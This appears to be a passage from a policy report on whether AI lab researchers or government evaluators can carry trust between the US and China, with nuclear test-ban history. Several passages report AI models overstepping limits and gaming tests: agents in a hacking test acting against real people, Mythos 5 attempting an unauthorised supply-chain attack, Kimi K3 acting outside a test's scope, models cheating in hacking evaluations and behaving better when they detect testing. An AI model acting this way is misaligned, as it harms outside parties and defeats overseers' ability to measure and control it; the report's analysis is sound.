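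| Singapore document, 2026 | People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | People from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group |

Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, endorsed stronger limits than any leader of the American companies in that count. He had also signed the red lines agreed in Beijing. Yet Z.ai has kept building more capable models. Zhang may believe that a ban should bind everyone at once, as many American researchers do, but his signature didn't commit Z.ai to anything, so a rival can't tell from it whether he does.

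The Singapore document is more detailed, with priorities such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in their individual capacities, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is listed. Casper and Mindermann call the result a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and say that agreeing on research priorities benefits every party and puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. This helps explain why competitors could agree, but it also makes the agreement poor evidence of what any of them would give up.

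They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. That weakens the case for exchanges between labs, because a Chinese or American researcher can learn a safeguard from a counterpart in the other country and still work for a company that won't spend the money on it.

According to the dialogues' organisers, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, and in Shanghai the scientists presented their recommendations to senior officials and company executives. These included compulsory safety evaluations and internationally verifiable red lines. The organisers do not name any law, company policy or model that changed as a result.

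The timing of the Shanghai meeting is weak evidence that it influenced officials. It ended on 25 July 2025, and the next day Premier Li Qiang addressed the World AI Conference in the same city. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him calling there for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". The conference also issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals, according to *World AI Conference Recap*. Officials must have drafted most of the plan before the scientists finished their statement. Earlier dialogues may have influenced the drafters, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

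Geoffrey Hinton, the foreigner with the most visible access that week, no longer worked for a lab. The Nobel laureate had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, on 24 July. Hinton could discuss risks without promoting an employer's products, but he couldn't say what was happening inside Google's newest models.

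### What the companies have promised

Companies in both countries have made formal safety promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers, only one of them (Zhipu) from mainland China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about their safety work.

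The two sets of promises overlap considerably, so each side's experts at least recognise similar precautions. The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish policies sooner. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with such published policies, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before Seoul. No company in either country is publicly known to have adopted a limit because a company in the other had done so.

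American companies later made further promises to their own government. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

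Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the accord during the cryptography scare. He called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's commercial leadership and national security, as Caputo and colleagues reported. The accord may make American models safer, but Clayton's description of this cooperation will not encourage Chinese researchers to treat American lab staff as independent scientists.

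### Why lab staff are awkward messengers

Lab researchers answer to employers that want to win, and many own shares in those companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Even if foreign listeners are sure that a researcher is sincere about the dangers of AI, they have to allow for the fact that the researcher works for a company whose value depends on building it quickly.

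Even a lab's chief executive can't make commitments for the United States, and the government may punish a company that sets its own limits. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Tanner and colleagues report that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If an American lab promised Chinese colleagues that its models would never select military targets, it might lose government contracts for keeping that promise.

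Three sets of rules also narrow what lab staff can say or agree to.

- **Secrecy.** Confidentiality agreements cover unreleased models and training methods, which are the subjects on which lab staff know most.
- **Competition law.** American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. If two labs agreed to delay their next models, they could face a lawsuit even if their motive was safety, so their lawyers would want the government's approval first.
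- **Export rules.** Giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. Published research is mostly exempt.

Researchers who obey all three can safely discuss what they have already published. This is still useful, because people can explain their work better in conversation than in a paper, but their counterparts could have learned most of it from the papers alone.

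The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has made such conversations look worse. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

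A company can distil an American lab's model by collecting its outputs through ordinary accounts, so ending scientific contact would do little to prevent distillation. But an American who explains how a lab trains a model to refuse dangerous requests now has to consider whether the explanation would help someone to copy the model without its refusals. Because a copy may lack those refusals, distillation is itself a safety problem, and researchers from the two countries could usefully work on it together. The accusation makes it hard for either side to propose that. Someone from Alibaba contributed to the Singapore document only months before the agencies named the company.

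### When weapons scientists used their access

Scientists who know a technology best may also use their access to political leaders to protect it from restrictions. In June 1957 Dwight Eisenhower was considering a halt to nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union had just offered to accept monitoring posts on its territory. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a halt, brought three physicists to the White House: Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the Livermore weapons laboratory, and their colleague Mark Mills.

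They told Eisenhower that further testing would let them build "clean" bombs with almost no radioactive fallout, and that a ban would therefore preserve the dirtier weapons people feared. Two days later Eisenhower repeated the argument to reporters, saying that the scientists wanted four or five more years to produce a completely clean bomb, but no such bomb ever entered the American arsenal.

The physicists had the advantages that lab researchers have today. They knew the technology before anyone else, the president needed what they knew, and he had no easy way to check their forecast about weapons that did not yet exist. They may well have believed the forecast, but their laboratory designed new bombs, and a test ban would have taken away much of its work.

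Their influence didn't last. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and brought a wider group of scientists into the White House. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe examined the case for a test ban and how to monitor one. In April 1958 Eisenhower told Killian that Teller, Lawrence and Mills had never completely convinced him. By November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, and the halt lasted almost three years. Giving other scientists better access to Eisenhower probably did more to promote restraint than the weapons scientists' expertise had done to prevent it, though fear of fallout and pressure from abroad also mattered.

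Jimmy Carter had a similar experience in 1978. In May he approved a negotiating position for a five-year ban on all nuclear tests. In June Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, told him they could not keep the country's weapons reliable without testing. By September the United States was seeking only a three-year ban, and the negotiations never produced a treaty. Agnew later said he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

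Agnew had reason to exaggerate his own importance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed a long ban, and Carter needed the Senate's support for a separate missile treaty. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos before Agnew, disagreed with the directors. He, the weapons designer Carson Mark and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that August that the laboratories could maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. After 1992 the laboratories did so for decades, although with computers far more powerful than any available in 1978.

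AI labs could use their access in the same way. A president considering a joint slowdown with China would ask the leading companies whether it was safe, and they could answer that only a more capable model would provide the tools to control the next one. They might be right, but the president, like Carter, would be relying on people with both the best information and a strong interest in the answer.

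### The labs' calls for limits

The comparison is unfair to AI labs in one important respect, because many of their staff have asked for limits. Nolan reported that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The weapons laboratories' directors never asked a president to help build the means of stopping their work. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Two willing players in the stag hunt version of the trust game lack this kind of shared expectation.

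However, the statement was addressed to the American government, and nearly all its signatories worked for four American companies. It could help those companies coordinate, but it doesn't create shared expectations between them and Chinese labs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

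Chinese state media were much less generous when American executives went further. On 12 September Amodei wrote that the leading labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the executives wanted to maintain market dominance. It noted that their companies were buying more computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) argued that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. State media have their own reasons to say this, but an honest Chinese analyst could reach the same conclusion from the companies' spending.

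On 30 November, Anthropic announced its training delay and said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

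A limit on capability should reassure China more than a general pause would. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead. If everyone stops for six months, the American labs are still nine months ahead. If they reach a limit first and wait there for six months while Chinese labs catch up, their lead falls to three months. An American company that wanted only to protect its position would therefore prefer the pause. This makes OpenAI's proposal better evidence of good faith than a proposal for a pause would be, provided that the limit would hold American labs back. A limit would barely slow them if it were set far above today's models, or if they could pass it quickly because they had more safety staff.

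Much depends on how anyone would measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, while one that gives it a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can become much more capable without predicting ordinary text any better.

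Americans could measure the perplexity of a Chinese model themselves if its developer had published the weights. Chinese researchers couldn't do the same with an unreleased American model, so they would have to accept figures from the lab or from someone the lab had given access. Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's numbers is welcome openness between two competitors, but Beijing would still be relying on an American company's claims about its own models.

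## Government AI evaluators as carriers of trust

Chinese officials who doubt an American company's figures would want someone else to check the figures, and government AI evaluators already do this for their own governments. They test models from several competing developers and don't sell any themselves. They also work for the state whose behaviour a rival is trying to predict. This gives their findings more official weight than a company's, but it makes the evaluators less independent of that state.

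### The bodies in late 2026

The Biden administration created the American evaluator as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

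| Body | Legal standing | Access to models | Answers to | Contact between US and Chinese sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American centre (CAISSI) | Office within NIST, with no law of its own | Voluntary agreements with American labs; Chinese models with public weights | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | No regular meetings announced |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of a ministry, with no law of its own | Voluntary agreements with developers | Technology ministers | Works closely with the American centre only |
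| China's AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of institutes with government backing | Mainly published models | Its members, several of them state bodies | Seeks foreign contacts; no regular meetings with the American centre announced |
| International network of evaluators | Voluntary, with no treaty | Through its members | Its members | The United States was a founding member; China was not |

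The American centre has good access to models for such a small office. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do if misused. This access depends on the companies' consent. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can rename or shrink the centre fairly easily.

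Britain's institute has about eight times as much money. It has worked with its American counterpart since 2024, when the two agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI has also announced partnerships with Canada, France, Germany and Australia, but its announcements include none with a Chinese body. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" on AI security (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Britain has dealt with China through wider forums. It invited China to the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Yi Zeng, who now heads the AI safety institute in Beijing, sat on the advisory panel for an international scientific report that AISI coordinated.

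China launched its association in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris. The members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did less testing of its own than the British and American bodies. Several members test models themselves, but the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, is responsible for the compulsory assessments before a public launch. An American evaluator's technical counterparts in China would therefore not be the people with authority over releases.

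Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the US government left its institute out of the Paris summit. The summit would have been a natural place for the American and Chinese bodies to meet.

The network of evaluators first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run joint tests of AI agents and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. This work helps allies compare methods. Singapore, a member on good terms with both the United States and China, could probably pass those methods on to Chinese institutes, many of which already work with researchers in Singapore.

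### Results that a rival can repeat

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of work a rival can check. Z.ai published the model's weights in June. CAISI ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that its equipment was working properly.

CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. Z.ai had placed the model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test of its own. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. A Chinese institute could run the public tests on the same weights and say whether the American results were correct.

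Evidence of this kind can persuade a sceptic much more than an assurance can. Suppose Z.ai announces that its next model refuses all requests to build attacks, and an American evaluator puts a 40% chance on this being true. Suppose also that, if the claim is false, the model complies with 5% of such requests. The evaluator sends 100 requests and the model refuses every one. A model that complied with 5% of requests would refuse all 100 only about 0.6% of the time, so the evaluator's belief should rise to 99%. In the earlier example, an assurance from an honest but poorly informed scientist raised belief only to 43%.

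But the evaluator would have learned nothing about China's unreleased models, and anyone with this model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. A model may also behave better when it detects a test.

Regular contact between evaluators could have been useful in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on the 16th and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A Chinese counterpart would have had four days to repeat the main tests and, if the results held up, ask Moonshot to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights, which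 it could not recall afterwards.

Repeating the test would also have made the result more precise. A model with a 30% success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so K3's true success rate may be noticeably higher than its score.

### A good fit with the agenda

Evaluators' daily work is also close to what the two governments have discussed. Scott Bessent has proposed exchanging pre-release testing practices, and evaluators could help staff the planned incident channel. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. According to the same article, the plan leaves out private companies. The American centre could partly fill that gap because it is industry's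 main contact in government for testing.

Some of the material for an exchange is already public. NIST lists the centre's guide to preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Anyone can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, so Chinese evaluators could start an exchange by commenting, without needing a visa or waiting for a summit.

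British evaluators have shown that a state body will report its own failures. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AISI's AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this, tightened its security and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. The disclosure somewhat embarrassed the British government, and an incident channel would require similarly embarrassing reports from Washington and Beijing.

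Chinese developers have had similar trouble. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 among several models that acted outside the intended scope of a safety test. Methods of containing a model during tests might be a good first subject for an exchange, because both countries need them and they reveal much less about how to attack a network than the tests do.

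### Low rank and frequent upheaval

The American centre's closeness to government has not given it much authority. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order of 2 June, set up the government's voluntary pre-release reviews and assigned their design to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. These agencies had to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The order also called for a classified process to decide which models the reviews should cover. American evaluators could therefore struggle to explain to a Chinese counterpart even why they had tested a particular model.

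The centre gets $10 million a year, and its leadership keeps changing. A Chinese institute that began building a relationship with the centre's leader in April would have been dealing with a third leader by the end of July. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days (ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

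Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money. If so, it would help the centre get the access that evaluators badly need. But critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A Chinese reader would have the same worry about any finding favourable to an American model.

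The centre also stopped publishing its assessments for a time, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has since published work under its new name. A foreign counterpart who stopped hearing from it would have struggled to tell whether the US government had changed its policy or only its staff.

### Intelligence and competition

Chinese evaluators would also have to assume that anything they tell the centre reaches American intelligence agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners in developing and running tests. The Department of Commerce said in 2025 that the centre would also work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on chip exports to China.

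These ties grew closer in 2026. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme and wanted access to "all" models. In September, the NSA and other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Americans have similar reasons to be careful with Chinese institutes, several of which belong to the state.

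One advantage of close ties to intelligence is that the president is more likely to hear about a test result if the NSA believes it. Unlike Soviet biologists, who could not find out what their military was doing, evaluators with security clearances may know at least some of their government's secrets, though they are not free to share them.

The tests are sensitive too, and not only because some of them contain knowledge about weapons. Even a harmless test loses value when developers can see the questions, because they can train a model to answer those questions without making it more capable in general. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 hint at this:

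| Programming test | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 78% |

The tests measure different skills, which may partly explain the difference. If CAISI gave PortBench to a Chinese institute and the questions reached developers, CAISI could no longer trust the scores. Evaluators could more safely share how they design tests while keeping the questions private.

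Beijing's most understandable objection is that the centre openly works for one side. Its mandate includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. The assessments that NIST lists from June 2025 onwards are of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, with American models included for comparison. When the first of these appeared, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report on GLM-5.2 also gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have little to do with the model's safety.

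A measurement can be accurate even when it serves competition. The same report says GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack and was probably more robust than other open-weight models. A centre interested only in propaganda would have left that out. The choice of which results to publish is harder to defend. If CAISI finds a serious weakness in an unreleased American model, Chinese officials may never hear of it.

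Chinese evaluators can repeat American tests of Chinese models, but they have to take the results for American models on trust. CAISI tested the capabilities of American models with some safeguards switched off, and the companies don't offer that version to the public. An exchange would look much fairer if each side let the other run a few agreed tests on one of its closed models, perhaps at a neutral site. That would need the developers' consent and government permission, which evaluators can't give.

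### Mismatched counterparts in Geneva

The official AI talks of 14 May 2024 reportedly brought together technical experts from Washington and political officials from Beijing. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Chinese accounts also listed officials from the ministries for science and industry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. But these agencies make policy, so a specialist in testing models would have had few counterparts in the Chinese delegation.

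Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two governments held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

Each side could reasonably have concluded that the other wasn't serious. The Americans met diplomats who would not discuss safety and seemed to be using the meeting to complain about chips. The Chinese may have thought the American experts were collecting information, since they wanted to discuss safety while their government restricted China's access to chips. Beijing may also have wanted political officials to settle the terms before it let technical staff speak. That would fit Xiao Qian's observation that Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a condition for cooperation.

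In 2026 the delegations matched better, because trade and finance officials led both. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were outside the September talks. Beijing went ahead with the talks anyway, which removed the obstacle of 2024, at least for one meeting. If the two governments add a technical group, China will probably need to send both an institute that runs tests and the regulator that can act on the results, because no single Chinese body does what CAISI does.

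### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Governments have previously asked technical delegations to prepare the way for restraint. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Their governments had chosen them, as governments would choose AI evaluators today. James Fisk, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Americans, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet group.

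In about seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide system of roughly 180 monitoring posts, some on ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The day after they finished, Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year while the talks went on.

This is unusually good evidence that experts can affect restraint. Eisenhower had wanted to know whether a halt to nuclear tests could be monitored, and he acted as soon as the experts told him it could. But the Soviet Union had also put pressure on him by announcing its own halt in March.

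The agreement began to break down within five months. The experts had based their estimate for underground explosions largely on a single American test. New tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than they had expected. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that the system would be much less effective than the experts had thought. By American estimates, it could reliably tell explosions from earthquakes only above about 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, perhaps enough to make a 300-kiloton bomb look like a one-kiloton bomb.

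The Americans were right about the October data, and later work confirmed that cavities can muffle explosions. But Soviet negotiators considered the science settled and refused to reopen it. They had some reason to be suspicious, because opponents of a ban in the United States were eager to find ways of cheating, and each discovery led Washington to want more posts or inspections on Soviet soil. A new group of experts met late in 1959 but failed to agree, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

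Politics had not distorted the scientists' judgement on every subject. In the summer of 1959 the two sides took less than three weeks to agree on how to detect high-altitude nuclear tests. They disagreed about underground tests, where the technical answer would determine how many foreigners could enter the Soviet Union. The original experts had left politicians to decide the number of inspections and who could veto them.

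AI evaluators' estimates are even less stable. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it can use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to delay any model that scored above 60% on a hacking test. Within months, testers might find that the same model scored 80% with more computing power. Whichever government announced this would seem to be changing the terms to hold back the other's models. The governments could reduce that danger by agreeing beforehand when to revise the test, and by having evaluators from both countries run the new version before either government relied on it.

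### American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1992

Contact between official laboratories went much further after the Cold War. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. By 1993, Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart at Sarov were running joint physics experiments.

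The most useful work was on guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Russia had hundreds of tons of both, and its old security system had relied heavily on closed borders and police surveillance. Talks between the US and Russian governments on improving it had moved slowly. In 1994 the US Energy Department let its laboratories deal directly with Russian institutes, and within months they were installing sensors, locks and better methods of accounting for the material. The arrangement later covered many sensitive sites.

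Russia opened places that it had kept secret for decades, which counts as restraint, and trust between the scientists probably made that easier. The scientists could agree on what a storeroom needed without asking diplomats to draft the terms. But the governments had already decided that loose nuclear material threatened them both, and the United States paid. Russian laboratories were desperate for money. In 1996 the director of the Snezhinsk laboratory killed himself, reportedly in despair because he couldn't pay his staff. Chinese AI institutes don't need American money, so Washington would have much less to offer them.

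The cooperation lasted more than twenty years and survived serious quarrels over Kosovo and Georgia, but not Russia's annexation of Crimea. Late in 2014 Moscow told the Americans that it would end most of the joint security work, and in 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research. The scientists who had built the relationship could not prevent either decision.

### American and Chinese laboratories before the Cox Report

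The same three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, tried something similar with China from the mid-1990s. Their partners included the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify arms control agreements and track nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated a modern security system at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing designs for American nuclear warheads. The report described scientific visits as one of China's opportunities to collect secrets. Scholars at Stanford and elsewhere disputed much of the report, but the laboratory exchange ended that year. Congress restricted visits to the laboratories by people from China and other countries it considered sensitive.

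Relations were also bad for other reasons. Earlier in May, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident, and Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. The report alone therefore does not explain the collapse, but its accusation of theft was particularly damaging to the laboratories because it turned their friendly contacts into evidence against them.

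The two governments resumed some of the work in 2004, this time through civilian nuclear agencies. They held another demonstration of security technology in Beijing in 2005 and opened a joint training centre there in 2016. The earlier exchange may have helped by showing both sides what such work involved. But cooperation took five years to restart, and the weapons scientists' own programme never resumed.

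The scientists seem to have got on well in both exchanges, so personal trust can't explain why one lasted two decades and the other only a few years. The Russian programme had a large budget and powerful supporters in Congress, and it addressed a danger that both governments could see. The Chinese programme was small and had no comparable supporters when the accusations came. An exchange between AI evaluators would start in a position more like the Chinese programme's, since American agencies are already accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. An exchange on a narrow subject with an obvious benefit to each country, such as containing models during tests, would be easier to defend before Congress than a general programme of scientific friendship.

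### Evaluators and lab researchers compared

Unofficial contacts such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can be harder for governments to stop than official ones, but lab researchers who join them bring their employers' commercial interests. Government evaluators bring their government's interests instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by outside testers whom the companies choose. This overlooks what CAISI and AISI publish, but both still need a company's permission to test a closed model before its release.

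| | Government evaluators | Lab researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Models from several developers, usually close to release | Their own company's models, from the start of training |
| Access | Inside government, but low in rank and often without a permanent leader | Through company executives, some of whom meet presidents |
| Power to commit | Can carry out what their government agrees, but can't bind it | Can help to change their company's models, but can't bind a state |
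| Independence | From the companies, largely; from their government, no | From their government, partly; from their company, no |
| Ability to check claims | Strong for published models; depends on permission for closed ones | Strong for published models; weak for competitors' closed ones |
| Survival in a political downturn | Weak: either government can stop official contact at once | Somewhat better: papers and private meetings can continue, within travel and export rules |
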